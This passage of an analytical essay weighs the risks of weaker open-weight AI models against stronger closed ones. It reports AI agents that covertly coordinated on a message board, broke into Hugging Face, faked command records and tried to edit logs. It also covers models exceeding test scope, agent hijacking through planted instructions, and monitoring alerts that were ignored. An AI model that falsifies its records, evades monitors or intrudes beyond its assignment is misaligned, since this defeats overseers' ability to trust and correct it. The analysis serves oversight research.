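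The Record, a cybersecurity news site, says it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not used an open model to analyse it. Separate activity triggered OpenAI's own alert, so the company might have traced its agents' actions anyway. But it confirmed the link to the attack by comparing findings with Hugging Face.

### What the attack does to the argument

The attack contradicted two premises of the defence argument. Premise 3 is that the stronger systems are trustworthy, but the intruder was one of the most capable systems anyone has described. Premise 4 is that defenders can use the stronger systems, but the defenders tried and could not. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US model attacked an American company and a Chinese open-source model provided the defensive solution.

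It also showed that useful defensive work does not always need the strongest model. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by about four months on short hacking tasks, but the staff needed it to read many records quickly and accurately without refusing, not to out-hack the intruder.

One case cannot show whether defenders with stronger models would usually win. In the July case, a closed model attacked people who were using a weaker open one, whereas the sceptics have in mind a flawed open model attacking people who have better closed ones. Spectacular failures also get more attention than attacks that stronger models prevent, so the cases we hear about are not a random sample. Anthropic mentions one prevented attack, at a bank where Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

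The refusals are also easier to fix than a gap in ability. OpenAI (2026) reports that by 28 July it had added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders its models with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But the next victim may meet the same refusals if it has not arranged access beforehand, and it would then have to apply during an attack. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

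OpenAI argues that its released products would have behaved much better. It reports that when it recreated the conditions with the ChatGPT harness and its standard instructions, the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. It also says its automatic reviewing system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in records of the attack. OpenAI has a great deal at stake and made these claims after it knew what to look for, but they are plausible. They also point to an advantage of closed models, since OpenAI can add such safeguards to every copy its customers use.

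OpenAI could also switch off the research model. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model and locked away the weights. Nobody can do this for every copy of a downloaded model, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The July attack therefore gives little reason to trust closed models, but it is fairly good evidence that a developer's ability to withdraw a model matters.

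### Can people trust the stronger systems?

OpenAI had seen some signs of the July behaviour earlier. An agent in a training run left its first note for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the company repaired its systems and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July, one day before the agents built a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. In terms of the earlier calculation, the defenders detected the agents more than once but did not stop them.

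Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Their agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached or whether the proposed remedies would be enough.

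In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately falsified the record so that they appeared to run one command while running another. They also tried to edit logs afterward, but failed to change the ones that mattered. Every falsified command that the researchers saw was an obvious test, and agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who wants to use such models as guards, because a defender needs to know what its own AI did, and these agents were looking for ways to make that record unreliable.

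Other disclosures show that the problem extends beyond one company and one unreleased model. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents built by large AI companies did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or made up results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

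The UK AI Security Institute measured a similar tendency in a controlled test. It gave models a simulated hacking assignment and counted how often they also attacked targets outside it by tampering with software the targets would install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, so customers would presumably see much lower rates. The comparison still suggests that a stronger model can be worse at staying within its assignment.

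In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had found that it did not reliably stay within the scope its instructions authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision is encouraging about OpenAI's judgement, but it counts against premise 4 as well as premise 3, because a model that its developer won't release can't protect anybody outside the company.

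These disclosures fit the middle case that Alexander's dilemma leaves out, in which closed models are good enough for everyday work but not for running a defence. How much a defender must trust its model depends on the job. Hugging Face did not have to trust GLM-5.2 very much, because the model read records on the company's own machines and people could check its conclusions. A company that lets a model propose repairs can test them before using them. Hunting a rogue agent across other people's networks requires the most trust, because a model that goes beyond its assignment there would be intruding on those networks itself.

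### Early access for defenders

The main attempt to put stronger models in defenders' hands is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could search their own software for flaws. By late May they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical severity. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

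Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects whose code many other products use. Its figures from 22 May show that fewer flaws had been removed than found.

| Stage, open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
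| High or critical flaws reported to the projects | 530 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

Of the model's findings that were checked, about 91% were real flaws, but patching them was slow. Serious flaws took two weeks on average, and some of the volunteers who maintain these projects asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, because projects usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

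By November, few fixes had arrived. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings in Anthropic's public record, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported these figures to a wider audience.

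The count of 217 almost certainly understates the benefit. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in one version of Firefox, so the count can't include every fix partners made to their own products. Some projects also patch flaws without announcing it. In three weeks, companies using a public Anthropic model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic says this was largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. But outsiders cannot check most of the claims. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

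Sceptics argue that the capability gap lets defenders act first, so the timing matters. GLM-5.3, the open model that nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test of writing attacks, came out at the end of August. VulnCheck's figures imply that Anthropic's record listed only about 200 fixes in September. So for shared open-source code, the months of warning produced a long list of known flaws and far fewer repairs, while companies that own their software did much better. A better model had made flaws easy to find, and progress now depended on how many people were available to check and repair them. Messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, another encryption project, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70.

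Governments and companies have begun to address this. In July the US government started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting and patching of flaws, and companies and foundations announced at least five joint projects within two months. IBM and Red Hat, which run one of these projects, have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). They adapt each fix to the old version a customer still runs, which removes a common reason for not updating. Companies outside the project must wait until the public version of the library includes the fix.

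Critics of the defence argument expect hospitals and small firms to be the last to get good protection. In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including some in healthcare, power and water. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access at that point.

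A small hospital may not need its own access to a strong model. It buys most of its software, and if a supplier uses one to find and fix a flaw, every customer benefits. This is a good reason for Anthropic to start with suppliers, and it weakens the objection. But the hospital still has to install the update, replace equipment that no longer receives updates, and notice an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

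For that last job, weaker open models may be more useful to small organisations than the best closed ones. In a comment on Hugging Face's disclosure, a reader asked whether someone without a rack of expensive processors could analyse an attack with the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, or would be left defenceless. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself runs on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers. Nobody in the exchange knew whether Qwen3.6-27B would be enough. It is also the model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment.

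## Does a very large number of copies make up for lower capability?

A model is a set of files that any number of computers can run at the same time, but the defence argument compares a strong model with a weaker one as if the two met only once. If a weaker model does much more of the world's work than a stronger one, its flaws have more chances to cause harm. Some critics of the sceptical position think this makes up for the weaker model's lower ability. This argument is convincing for accidents but much less so for takeover.

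### Why weaker models get so much of the work

The main reason is price. In October 2026 DeepSeek charged as little as $0.15 to process a million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic charged $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word. At those prices, a company can have DeepSeek's model read about 27 documents for what it costs to have Claude read one.

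Many jobs don't need the best model. Once a cheap model matches invoices accurately enough, a more capable one adds little, so cheap models tend to get the repetitive work, which companies automate in bulk. Some of the leading companies also can't serve everyone who wants their models. Google said on its *Q2 2026 earnings call* that it was still "supply constrained."

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many AI models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reported that open-weight models processed 36% of the gateway's tokens in July 2026 but accounted for just under 9% of spending. Customers therefore paid about six times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

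### What the adoption figures count

Downloads are the most common measure of the number of copies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million and Meta's Llama had 476 million.

But a download is only a request for a model's files. The distributor downloaded its model once, and its agent has since done about 73,000 tasks. A software team whose automatic tests fetch a tiny model after every change can add hundreds of downloads without using the model for real work. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. One of the most popular, Qwen3-0.6B, probably couldn't run an agent like the distributor's. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and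 Reddel, 2025) reports that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others.

Download counts also differ between sources. Google says people have downloaded its open Gemma models more than 900 million times. Lambert and Brand's March total for all American models was 723 million, which leaves at most about 250 million for Gemma after subtracting Llama's share. Gemma's growth in the four months between the two figures is hardly enough to explain the difference, so Google is probably counting more sources or more versions.

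The number of derived models, which other people make by fine-tuning a released one, is a better measure of influence. Of the new derived models that Lambert and Brand found on Hugging Face in February 2026, 69% were based on Qwen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on an open model also inherit its flaws. But Lambert and Brand's count covers only public uploads that name their parent model, so it leaves out companies' private fine-tuned versions. It also counts an upload that five people tried the same as one that a business depends on.

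The share of text processed comes closest to measuring how much work open models do. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. They found that open models had reached about a third of the traffic by late 2025. By mid-2026 the investor Tunguz put their share at 69%. Total traffic grew about 29-fold in a year, from 7 trillion tokens a week to 210 trillion in the week to 22 November 2026 (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026). Giveaways explain little of this growth, because free Chinese models make up only about 10% of the traffic, according to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*.

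OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to compare models and prices, so they probably use open models more than most people do. Its figures exclude model developers' own services, the large cloud platforms, consumer apps and private servers. Open models' share of tokens also rose quickly on Vercel's gateway, from 11% in April to a record 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). In June only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open model, which suggests that a few heavy users produce much of the volume.

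Token counts also don't measure how many tasks a model completes, because an agent rereads its instructions and earlier steps every time it acts, and each rereading adds to the count. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reported that DeepSeek's leading model cost OpenRouter users an average of less than one cent per million input tokens, partly because providers charge little for text the model has already processed. A large part of the 100 trillion tokens that DeepSeek handled in one week was therefore probably repeated text.

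Google's programming interfaces handled about 22 billion tokens a minute in mid-2026, or about 220 trillion a week. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reported 15 billion a minute, or about 150 trillion a week. If 69% of OpenRouter's November traffic went to open models, they processed about 145 trillion tokens a week there, a little over a quarter of the three figures combined. This comparison is rough because it mixes dates and omits ChatGPT and Anthropic on the closed side, and private servers and most cloud hosting on the open side. Open models' true share could be much lower or higher. In July 2026, Mozilla estimated that they had roughly a third of real-world use and 4% of the revenue.

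### From a rate to a number of incidents

A rare flaw can still cause many incidents if the model does enough work:

expected incidents = rate per action × actions per day × days until corrected

Suppose a model does one harmful thing per million actions, and all its copies together take ten million actions a day, which makes ten incidents a day. If the model is closed and the developer replaces it on day 10, the total is 100 incidents. Now suppose the model is open, and the developer publishes a repaired version on day 10 but half the operators never install it. Five incidents a day then continue for the other 355 days of the year, for a total of 100 + 1,775 = 1,875.

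The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Closed, everyone gets the fix | Open, half never update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,875 |
| The flaw is ten times rarer | 10 | about 188 |
| The copies take twice as many actions | 200 | 3,750 |
| The fix comes on day 1 | 10 | 1,830 |
| The fix comes on day 30 | 300 | 1,975 |
| Only a tenth of operators never update | 100 | 455 |
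| Nobody notices the flaw all year | 3,650 | 3,650 |

The rate of incidents and the volume of use affect open and closed models in the same proportion. For a closed model, the speed of the fix matters most, but it hardly matters for an open model because nearly all the incidents come from people who never install the fix. Until someone notices the flaw, openness makes no difference.

The example's invented numbers are on the low side. V4.1-Flash-1017, the DeepSeek model with the most traffic on OpenRouter, processed 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Assuming 10,000 tokens per action, it took about 930 million actions a day, 93 times the example's figure. The rate could also be higher. The distributor's agent conceals failures at 2,000 times the example's rate, although most of those failures do little damage. Testing before release would almost certainly miss a rate of one in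 a million.

It is harder to say whether half of operators would never update. In the fifth week after DeepSeek released a replacement for its model, the older version still processed 15 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the two versions' combined traffic, even though its customers could switch by choosing another name from a list.

The best-documented copies of open models are also the easiest to correct. DonanımHaber counted more than 40 providers serving DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, and each can replace the files for all its customers at once. If the provider acts, an open model it serves is therefore closer to a closed model than to one that people run themselves. Providers can't correct the copies on private servers, and nobody counts those copies.

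### Can attempts replace ability?

The formula assumes that a weaker model can do the harmful task. For a harder task, more copies help only if each has some chance of success, and that chance falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Suppose a strong model completes each step with 99% probability and a weaker one with 95%, and one failed step ruins the attempt.

| Steps in the task | Strong model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds | Weaker model's attempts per success of the strong one |
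|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 62 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.004% | about 3,800 |

If the weaker model is 27 times cheaper, as DeepSeek's was compared with Claude Opus 5.5, it produces more successes per dollar on tasks of up to about 80 steps, and the stronger model produces more on longer tasks. Palisade's replication experiment fits the upper part of the table, since about four runs of Qwen3.5-122B matched one run of Claude Opus 4.6 when refusals were excluded.

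A good harness lets a model retry a failed step, which helps weaker models more. But copies of one model share their weights and may all fail at the same obstacle, in which case a hundred attempts are barely better than ten. Failed attempts can also alert a defender.

Many small harms do not add up to a takeover, mainly because a takeover would require an AI system to gain resources and keep them while people resisted, probably over thousands of steps. Over that many steps, a small difference in reliability outweighs a very large difference in the number of copies. Ten thousand unpaid invoices cost money, but they don't combine into control over anything. The sceptics' premise that danger grows with relative capability therefore holds up fairly well for takeover, even against an opponent with millions of copies, but it fails for accidents, because most accidents are short and nobody resists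 them.

### Closed services have more users

A flaw in a closed service can reach people faster than one in an open model. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2026. If 900 million people each have the model do ten things a week, it takes about 1.3 billion actions a day. At one harmful act per million, that is about 1,290 incidents a day. Even if OpenAI fixed the flaw centrally on day 10, there would be about 12,900 incidents, almost seven times as many as the open model in the example causes in a year. OpenAI would have to fix the flaw within a day and a half to cause fewer incidents than the open model does in that year.

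Whether an open or a closed model causes more harm depends on how much work each does. If they do the same amount, the open one causes more harm after the fix appears. If the closed one does 20 times as much, it causes slightly more harm in ten days than the open one does in a year. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users almost at once, and so did the older version when OpenAI restored it.

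A closed developer has the power to correct its models, but it also has to decide to use it. OpenAI continued its evaluations for weeks after the first warning signs of the attack on Hugging Face. In the formula, those weeks count toward the days until corrected, as they would if an operator had ignored an update.

### Who has the computing power

Every copy needs a processor, so computing power limits what large numbers of copies can do in a contest. Large institutions almost certainly hold most of the computing power for AI. Nobody knows how much independent operators of open models have, though a rough estimate is possible. Lambert and Brand say that even downloads can't be counted exactly, because distribution is decentralised.

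Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. If such a processor handles 500 tokens a second, counting both input and output, it handles about 43 million a day. Google's APIs process about 32 trillion tokens a day, and matching that would take some 730,000 of these processors running around the clock. If 100,000 companies each owned one and ran it at full load, they could process about 14% as many tokens as Google's APIs.

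The companies' processors don't run at full load. If the distributor's agent uses 50,000 tokens for each of its 200 daily tasks, its processor is busy less than a quarter of the time. At that rate, the 100,000 companies would process about 3% of what Google does, and a million companies would process about 32%. The processing speed and the number of companies are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten. But the comparison overstates the independent operators' computing relative to Google's, because a token from a small model takes much less computing than one from a frontier model, and the figure for Google excludes its own apps and the machines on which it trains new models.

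The computing power of independent operators is also spread out. Each copy does its own job on its own network, so 100,000 copies would combine their power only if something made them act together. A rogue agent would pay $240,000 to $480,000 a day to run 10,000 copies of its own at the same rental prices, and bills of that size attract attention. But it would pay nothing for processors it broke into, or for the one it already ran on, which in the distributor's case is idle three quarters of the time.

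Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that institutions with more computing power can check those with less. This therefore seems right about contests between large numbers of agents, but it doesn't apply to the distributor's missing backups, because no institution is using its processors to look for them.

### When copies affect one another

The formula treats incidents as separate, but they may not be if many copies act on the same system. Harm can then grow faster than the number of errors. Suppose a customs office can correct 500 faulty forms a day by hand. If agents at hundreds of companies submit 400 a day, the office keeps up, and the harm is the sum of 400 small delays. If they submit 600 a day, 50% more, the backlog grows by 100 forms daily. After a month, 3,000 forms are waiting, and companies whose forms were correct are waiting behind them.

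Something similar happened in 2026 to the list for reporting Linux security flaws. Torvalds found it almost unmanageable once many people were using AI tools to search for flaws. The case shows that individually harmless acts can overwhelm a shared service that depends on a few people, though it isn't evidence of misalignment, because the tools were doing what people asked.

A shared system can also let copies find one another, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board before the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents all ran on one company's network, whereas private copies of an open model have no common server. They could in principle leave messages on public sites where many agents read and write, such as code repositories.

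Harm can also multiply when other software or models use a flawed output, as when agents copy faulty code that another agent wrote. Let R be the average number of new faults that each fault directly causes. If R is below 1, the total number of faults is the original number divided by (1 − R), which is twice the original at R = 0.5 and ten times at R = 0.9. If R is 1 or more, faults keep spreading until people intervene. Nobody has measured R for AI-written code. Tests and human review lower it, and a popular library that thousands of projects copy from raises it.

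Flaws can also spread when developers train new models on the output of existing ones. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the misaligned examples that made models dishonest were at least 1% of the training data. A flaw that appears once in a million actions is 10,000 times too rare to reach that level. Concealment at the distributor's rate of one task in 500, or 0.2%, is only five times too rare. An agent can earn a higher completion score by concealing a problem than by admitting it, so a developer who trained only on the highest-scoring records would keep a larger share of the concealments than of the admissions. That could raise concealment to 1% of the data. This is plausible but untested, and the misaligned examples in Liu's experiments were probably worse than a sentence missing from a report.

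Scientific research may be exposed too. Among research papers from 2026 that used only one family of language models, 44% used an open-weight family, including 22% that used Qwen, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). These figures don't measure how much each paper depends on its model. If Qwen misjudged some kind of text in a consistent direction, its mistakes would not cancel out across studies the way the separate mistakes of human readers tend to. A second team that repeated the work with the same model would get the same wrong result and take it for confirmation.

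## What if the weaker model already sits inside a critical system?

A rogue agent like the ones Palisade tested has to break into every machine it uses, but a hospital that installs a model to draft medical records gives it access to those records and asks it to write in them. The defence argument's fifth premise, that harm requires winning a contest, fails most clearly in cases like this. How much damage the model can do depends on what its operator allows and how quickly a person can step in. A stronger model elsewhere changes neither unless somebody connects it to the system.

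### Access already granted

Permissions are the rights a computer system gives a user or program, such as the right to read a file, change it or start a pump. The table shows the same flawed model in four jobs at an imaginary water company.

| What the model may do alone | Example | When an error takes effect | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise | Summarises maintenance logs | When somebody relies on the summary | A person who reads the logs |
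| Recommend | Suggests a chlorine dose | When an operator accepts it | The operator's judgement |
| Take steps that people can undo | Orders spare parts | At once | Cancelling the order |
| Control the physical process | Sets the chlorine dose | At once, and customers may already have drunk the water | A separate sensor that shuts off the dosing |

The last job takes no more skill than the second, since the model produces the same number in both. Even deliberate attacks depend heavily on access. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, British and American government testers judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it and gave it access to the network. An agent working inside the network already has that access.

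Tse and colleagues accept this point in general terms, writing that a model's risk can change considerably with where people use it, even if its abilities stay the same. This fits badly with their advice that releases well below the frontier need only light evaluation, because a developer can't know whether a weak model will end up in a chat window or a hospital.

How carefully people check a model's work can matter as much as which model they use. Suppose a hospital's model drafts 400 discharge summaries a day (notes that tell a patient's next doctor what happened) and leaves out a drug allergy in one in 500, the same rate at which the distributor's agent conceals failures.

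| Drafts with an omission | Share of omissions that doctors catch | Omissions that get through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | None | 292 |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | 146 |
| 1 in 500 | 90% | 29 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 37 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% | 7 |

If doctors catch half the omissions of a model that is four times as reliable, more omissions get through than when careful doctors check the worse model. The better model still helps if doctors are equally careful with both.

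In a control room, it also matters how quickly an operator notices a problem. If a wrong setting becomes dangerous after 20 minutes and the operator checks the screen once an hour, the operator has a one-in-three chance of seeing it in time. An operator who checks every 15 minutes will always see it in time, whichever model chose the setting.

### Where open models already work

The best-documented examples are hospitals in China. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 58 installations of DeepSeek's models in 48 of the country's 100 top-ranked hospitals by late June 2025, based on the hospitals' websites and official WeChat accounts. DeepSeek released R1 in January, the first installation dated from 10 February, and 37 of the 58 appeared within a month of that date.

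Hospitals said they used the model to help with diagnosis in 35 of the 58 installations, clinical records in 29, appointments in 28, and recommending treatments or drugs in 23. They described the medical uses as assistance, so formally a doctor decides. Appointments need no doctor's approval, and the model may well act alone there. Jiang and colleagues sorted the installations by task rather than by what the model was allowed to do, so it is hard to tell how often its output takes effect before anyone has read it.

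These figures come from hospitals' announcements, and hospitals like to appear modern. Jiang and colleagues left out hospitals that only planned to use DeepSeek, but even where a hospital has installed the model, few doctors may use it. Only 21 of the 58 announcements mentioned any assessment before use, 13 gave a result, and none explained how the hospital did the assessment.

*Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* reports results from actual use of a DeepSeek model that runs on a hospital's own machines and checks the records nurses write. The share of records with omissions fell from 7.19% to 1.79%, and the share with logical inconsistencies fell from 9.35% to 0.72%. The model can miss a mistake or report one that isn't there, but the nurses still write the records, so it probably has the least dangerous permissions among the hospital uses.

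There is less evidence from the armed forces. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two military hospitals that announced installations in early 2025. At Xinqiao Hospital, which belongs to China's Army Medical University, the model answers medical questions, supports case analysis, and writes medical documents. The People's Liberation Army General Hospital requires all data to stay inside the building. Both uses are medical, and neither gives the model a weapon or a command role. Özcan and colleagues mention an allegation that Meta's open models served Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it, but the allegation doesn't establish what the models were allowed to do.

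In the software industry, the clearest case is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack. The model worked as an analyst, reading records while the staff decided how to respond. Coding agents often have wider permissions because they have to run commands and change files to be useful. The *Loss of Control Playbook* describes an agent that wiped a production database and evidently needed nobody's approval to delete data.

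In most of these cases the model reads, drafts or recommends. But hospitals adopted these models within weeks, and an operator can widen a model's permissions without changing the model.

### How open models do in these roles

Unlike a chat model, an agent with access to email and files is vulnerable to agent hijacking. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries them out with its own permissions. The attacker needs no access of their own because the operator has already given it to the agent.

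In September 2025 CAISI, the AI testing centre within the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow planted instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio doesn't show how often this happened, and the American government was openly promoting American models when it published the result. But the original R1 did worse than R1-0528, and Chinese hospitals usually named the original.

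By 2026 the best open models had become better at resisting hijacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put agents in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. The testers picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, then tried it on new cases, where it never hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then wrote new attacks against each model, limited to one attacker's task and one route into the agent. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones, which ran with their developers' extra safeguards switched on.

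Closed models can be hijacked too. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. More capable models were not always harder to hijack. Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed, which is one reason CAISI recommends testing attacks over several attempts. If a planted instruction has a 1% chance of working in each email, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

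CAISI's private PortBench test asks an agent to rewrite a program in another programming language, then runs hidden checks on the result. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the checks and DeepSeek V4-Pro passed 43.8%, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was much closer to GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark of software repairs (75.3% against 81.0%). PortBench measures whether a program works, but a working program can still let an intruder in, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the code is insecure.

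The medical evidence is weaker. Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases, most of them simulated, and none tested a model that a hospital had installed. Thirteen of the studies noted inappropriate recommendations, compared with only one of the 58 hospital announcements. The median study used 21 cases. A model that makes no serious mistakes in 21 cases could still have a serious error rate of up to about 13%, at 95% confidence.

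These findings describe different kinds of failure, and few of them concern misalignment.

| Finding | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-0528 follows planted instructions far more often than American models | Weak security, since an attacker has to plant them |
| R1-0528 answers 94% of plainly malicious requests after a common trick, against 8% for American models | Openness to misuse |
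| GLM-5.2 fails more than half of PortBench's checks | Unreliability |
| Inappropriate medical recommendations in 13 of 27 studies | Unreliability |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro misled in 23.75% of ordinary tool-use tasks (Xu and colleagues) | Probably misalignment |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning kept adding copies after an instruction to leave the cluster alone (Zhang and colleagues) | Misalignment or poor understanding of the instruction |

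The last two tests are the most relevant because no attacker was involved and the model did something its user would not have wanted. The Qwen3-32B test is also the only one in which an open model ran a service and controlled its machines. Both tests were simulations, and closed models did as badly or worse in some of the same settings. The evidence therefore supports a general worry about flawed models in trusted positions, but it doesn't show that a misaligned open model has harmed a hospital or a power network.

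### The safety engineer's reply

A sceptic can answer that critical systems are already designed to tolerate failures. A boiler has a relief valve because its controls may fail, and a hospital pharmacist checks prescriptions because doctors make mistakes. A language model is one more part that sometimes fails, and a system that survives a broken pump or a tired nurse can survive its failures too. Closed models in the same position would also fail. For extra protection, a stronger model can review the weaker one's work.

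Evidence supports the reply. Before the hospital installed its nursing-record checker, about one record in 14 had an omission. A marginal-risk analysis would compare patients' safety with the checker to their safety before it, and a checker with a hidden flaw could still leave them safer.

Official advice on industrial control takes much the same approach. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means computer systems that control physical equipment, such as a dam or a water works. The agencies advise operators to test AI away from live equipment first, to limit its active control unless a person is involved, and to make sure every process can fall back to conventional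 automation or manual control.

Engineers divide a plant's computers into levels, from the sensors and valves at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5. CISA also says that small predictive models usually work on the lower levels, for instance to spot a bearing that is wearing out, while language models typically work on the business network. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, partly because they make up facts. If operators follow this advice, a misaligned open model at a power company could write a misleading report but won't be able to open a circuit breaker.

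### When the reply holds

The reply works best when something independent of the model reveals its failures. A chlorine sensor gives the same reading regardless of what the model writes, and CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other instruments and even against what they can see, hear and feel. Concealed failures are a harder problem because the component that failed also reports that all is well. Safety engineers can plan for a broken backup system if it triggers an alarm, but the distributor's agent triggers none. Hospitals have few independent checks of this kind for written work, since no instrument detects an allergy missing from a summary.

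Somebody also has to be able to take over when the AI fails, and reliance on AI can erode that ability. CISA warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need and may miss safety information that the AI has missed. False alarms distract them as well. In the hospital example, if doctors got used to good drafts and their catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, five times as many omissions would get through, although the model hadn't changed. The human backup is therefore weakest where the model has worked well for a long time.

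The advice is voluntary and covers only some of the places where models are used. It concerns physical equipment, so it mostly leaves out models that recommend drugs to doctors, which made up 23 of the 58 hospital installations. Even in factories, an operator may not know that a model is present because, according to CISA, some industrial devices now come with AI built in. The agencies tell buyers to ask suppliers for a list of software components and a way to switch the AI off.

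Closed models fail too, so replacing the open model with a closed one may not help, but this doesn't show that either is safe in a critical system. An open model has the advantage that the hospital's copy stays the same until the hospital changes it, so old test results still apply. A closed model can change overnight, as GPT-4o did. The open model's disadvantage, that no developer can see the copy or repair it remotely, matters mainly once a flaw exists.

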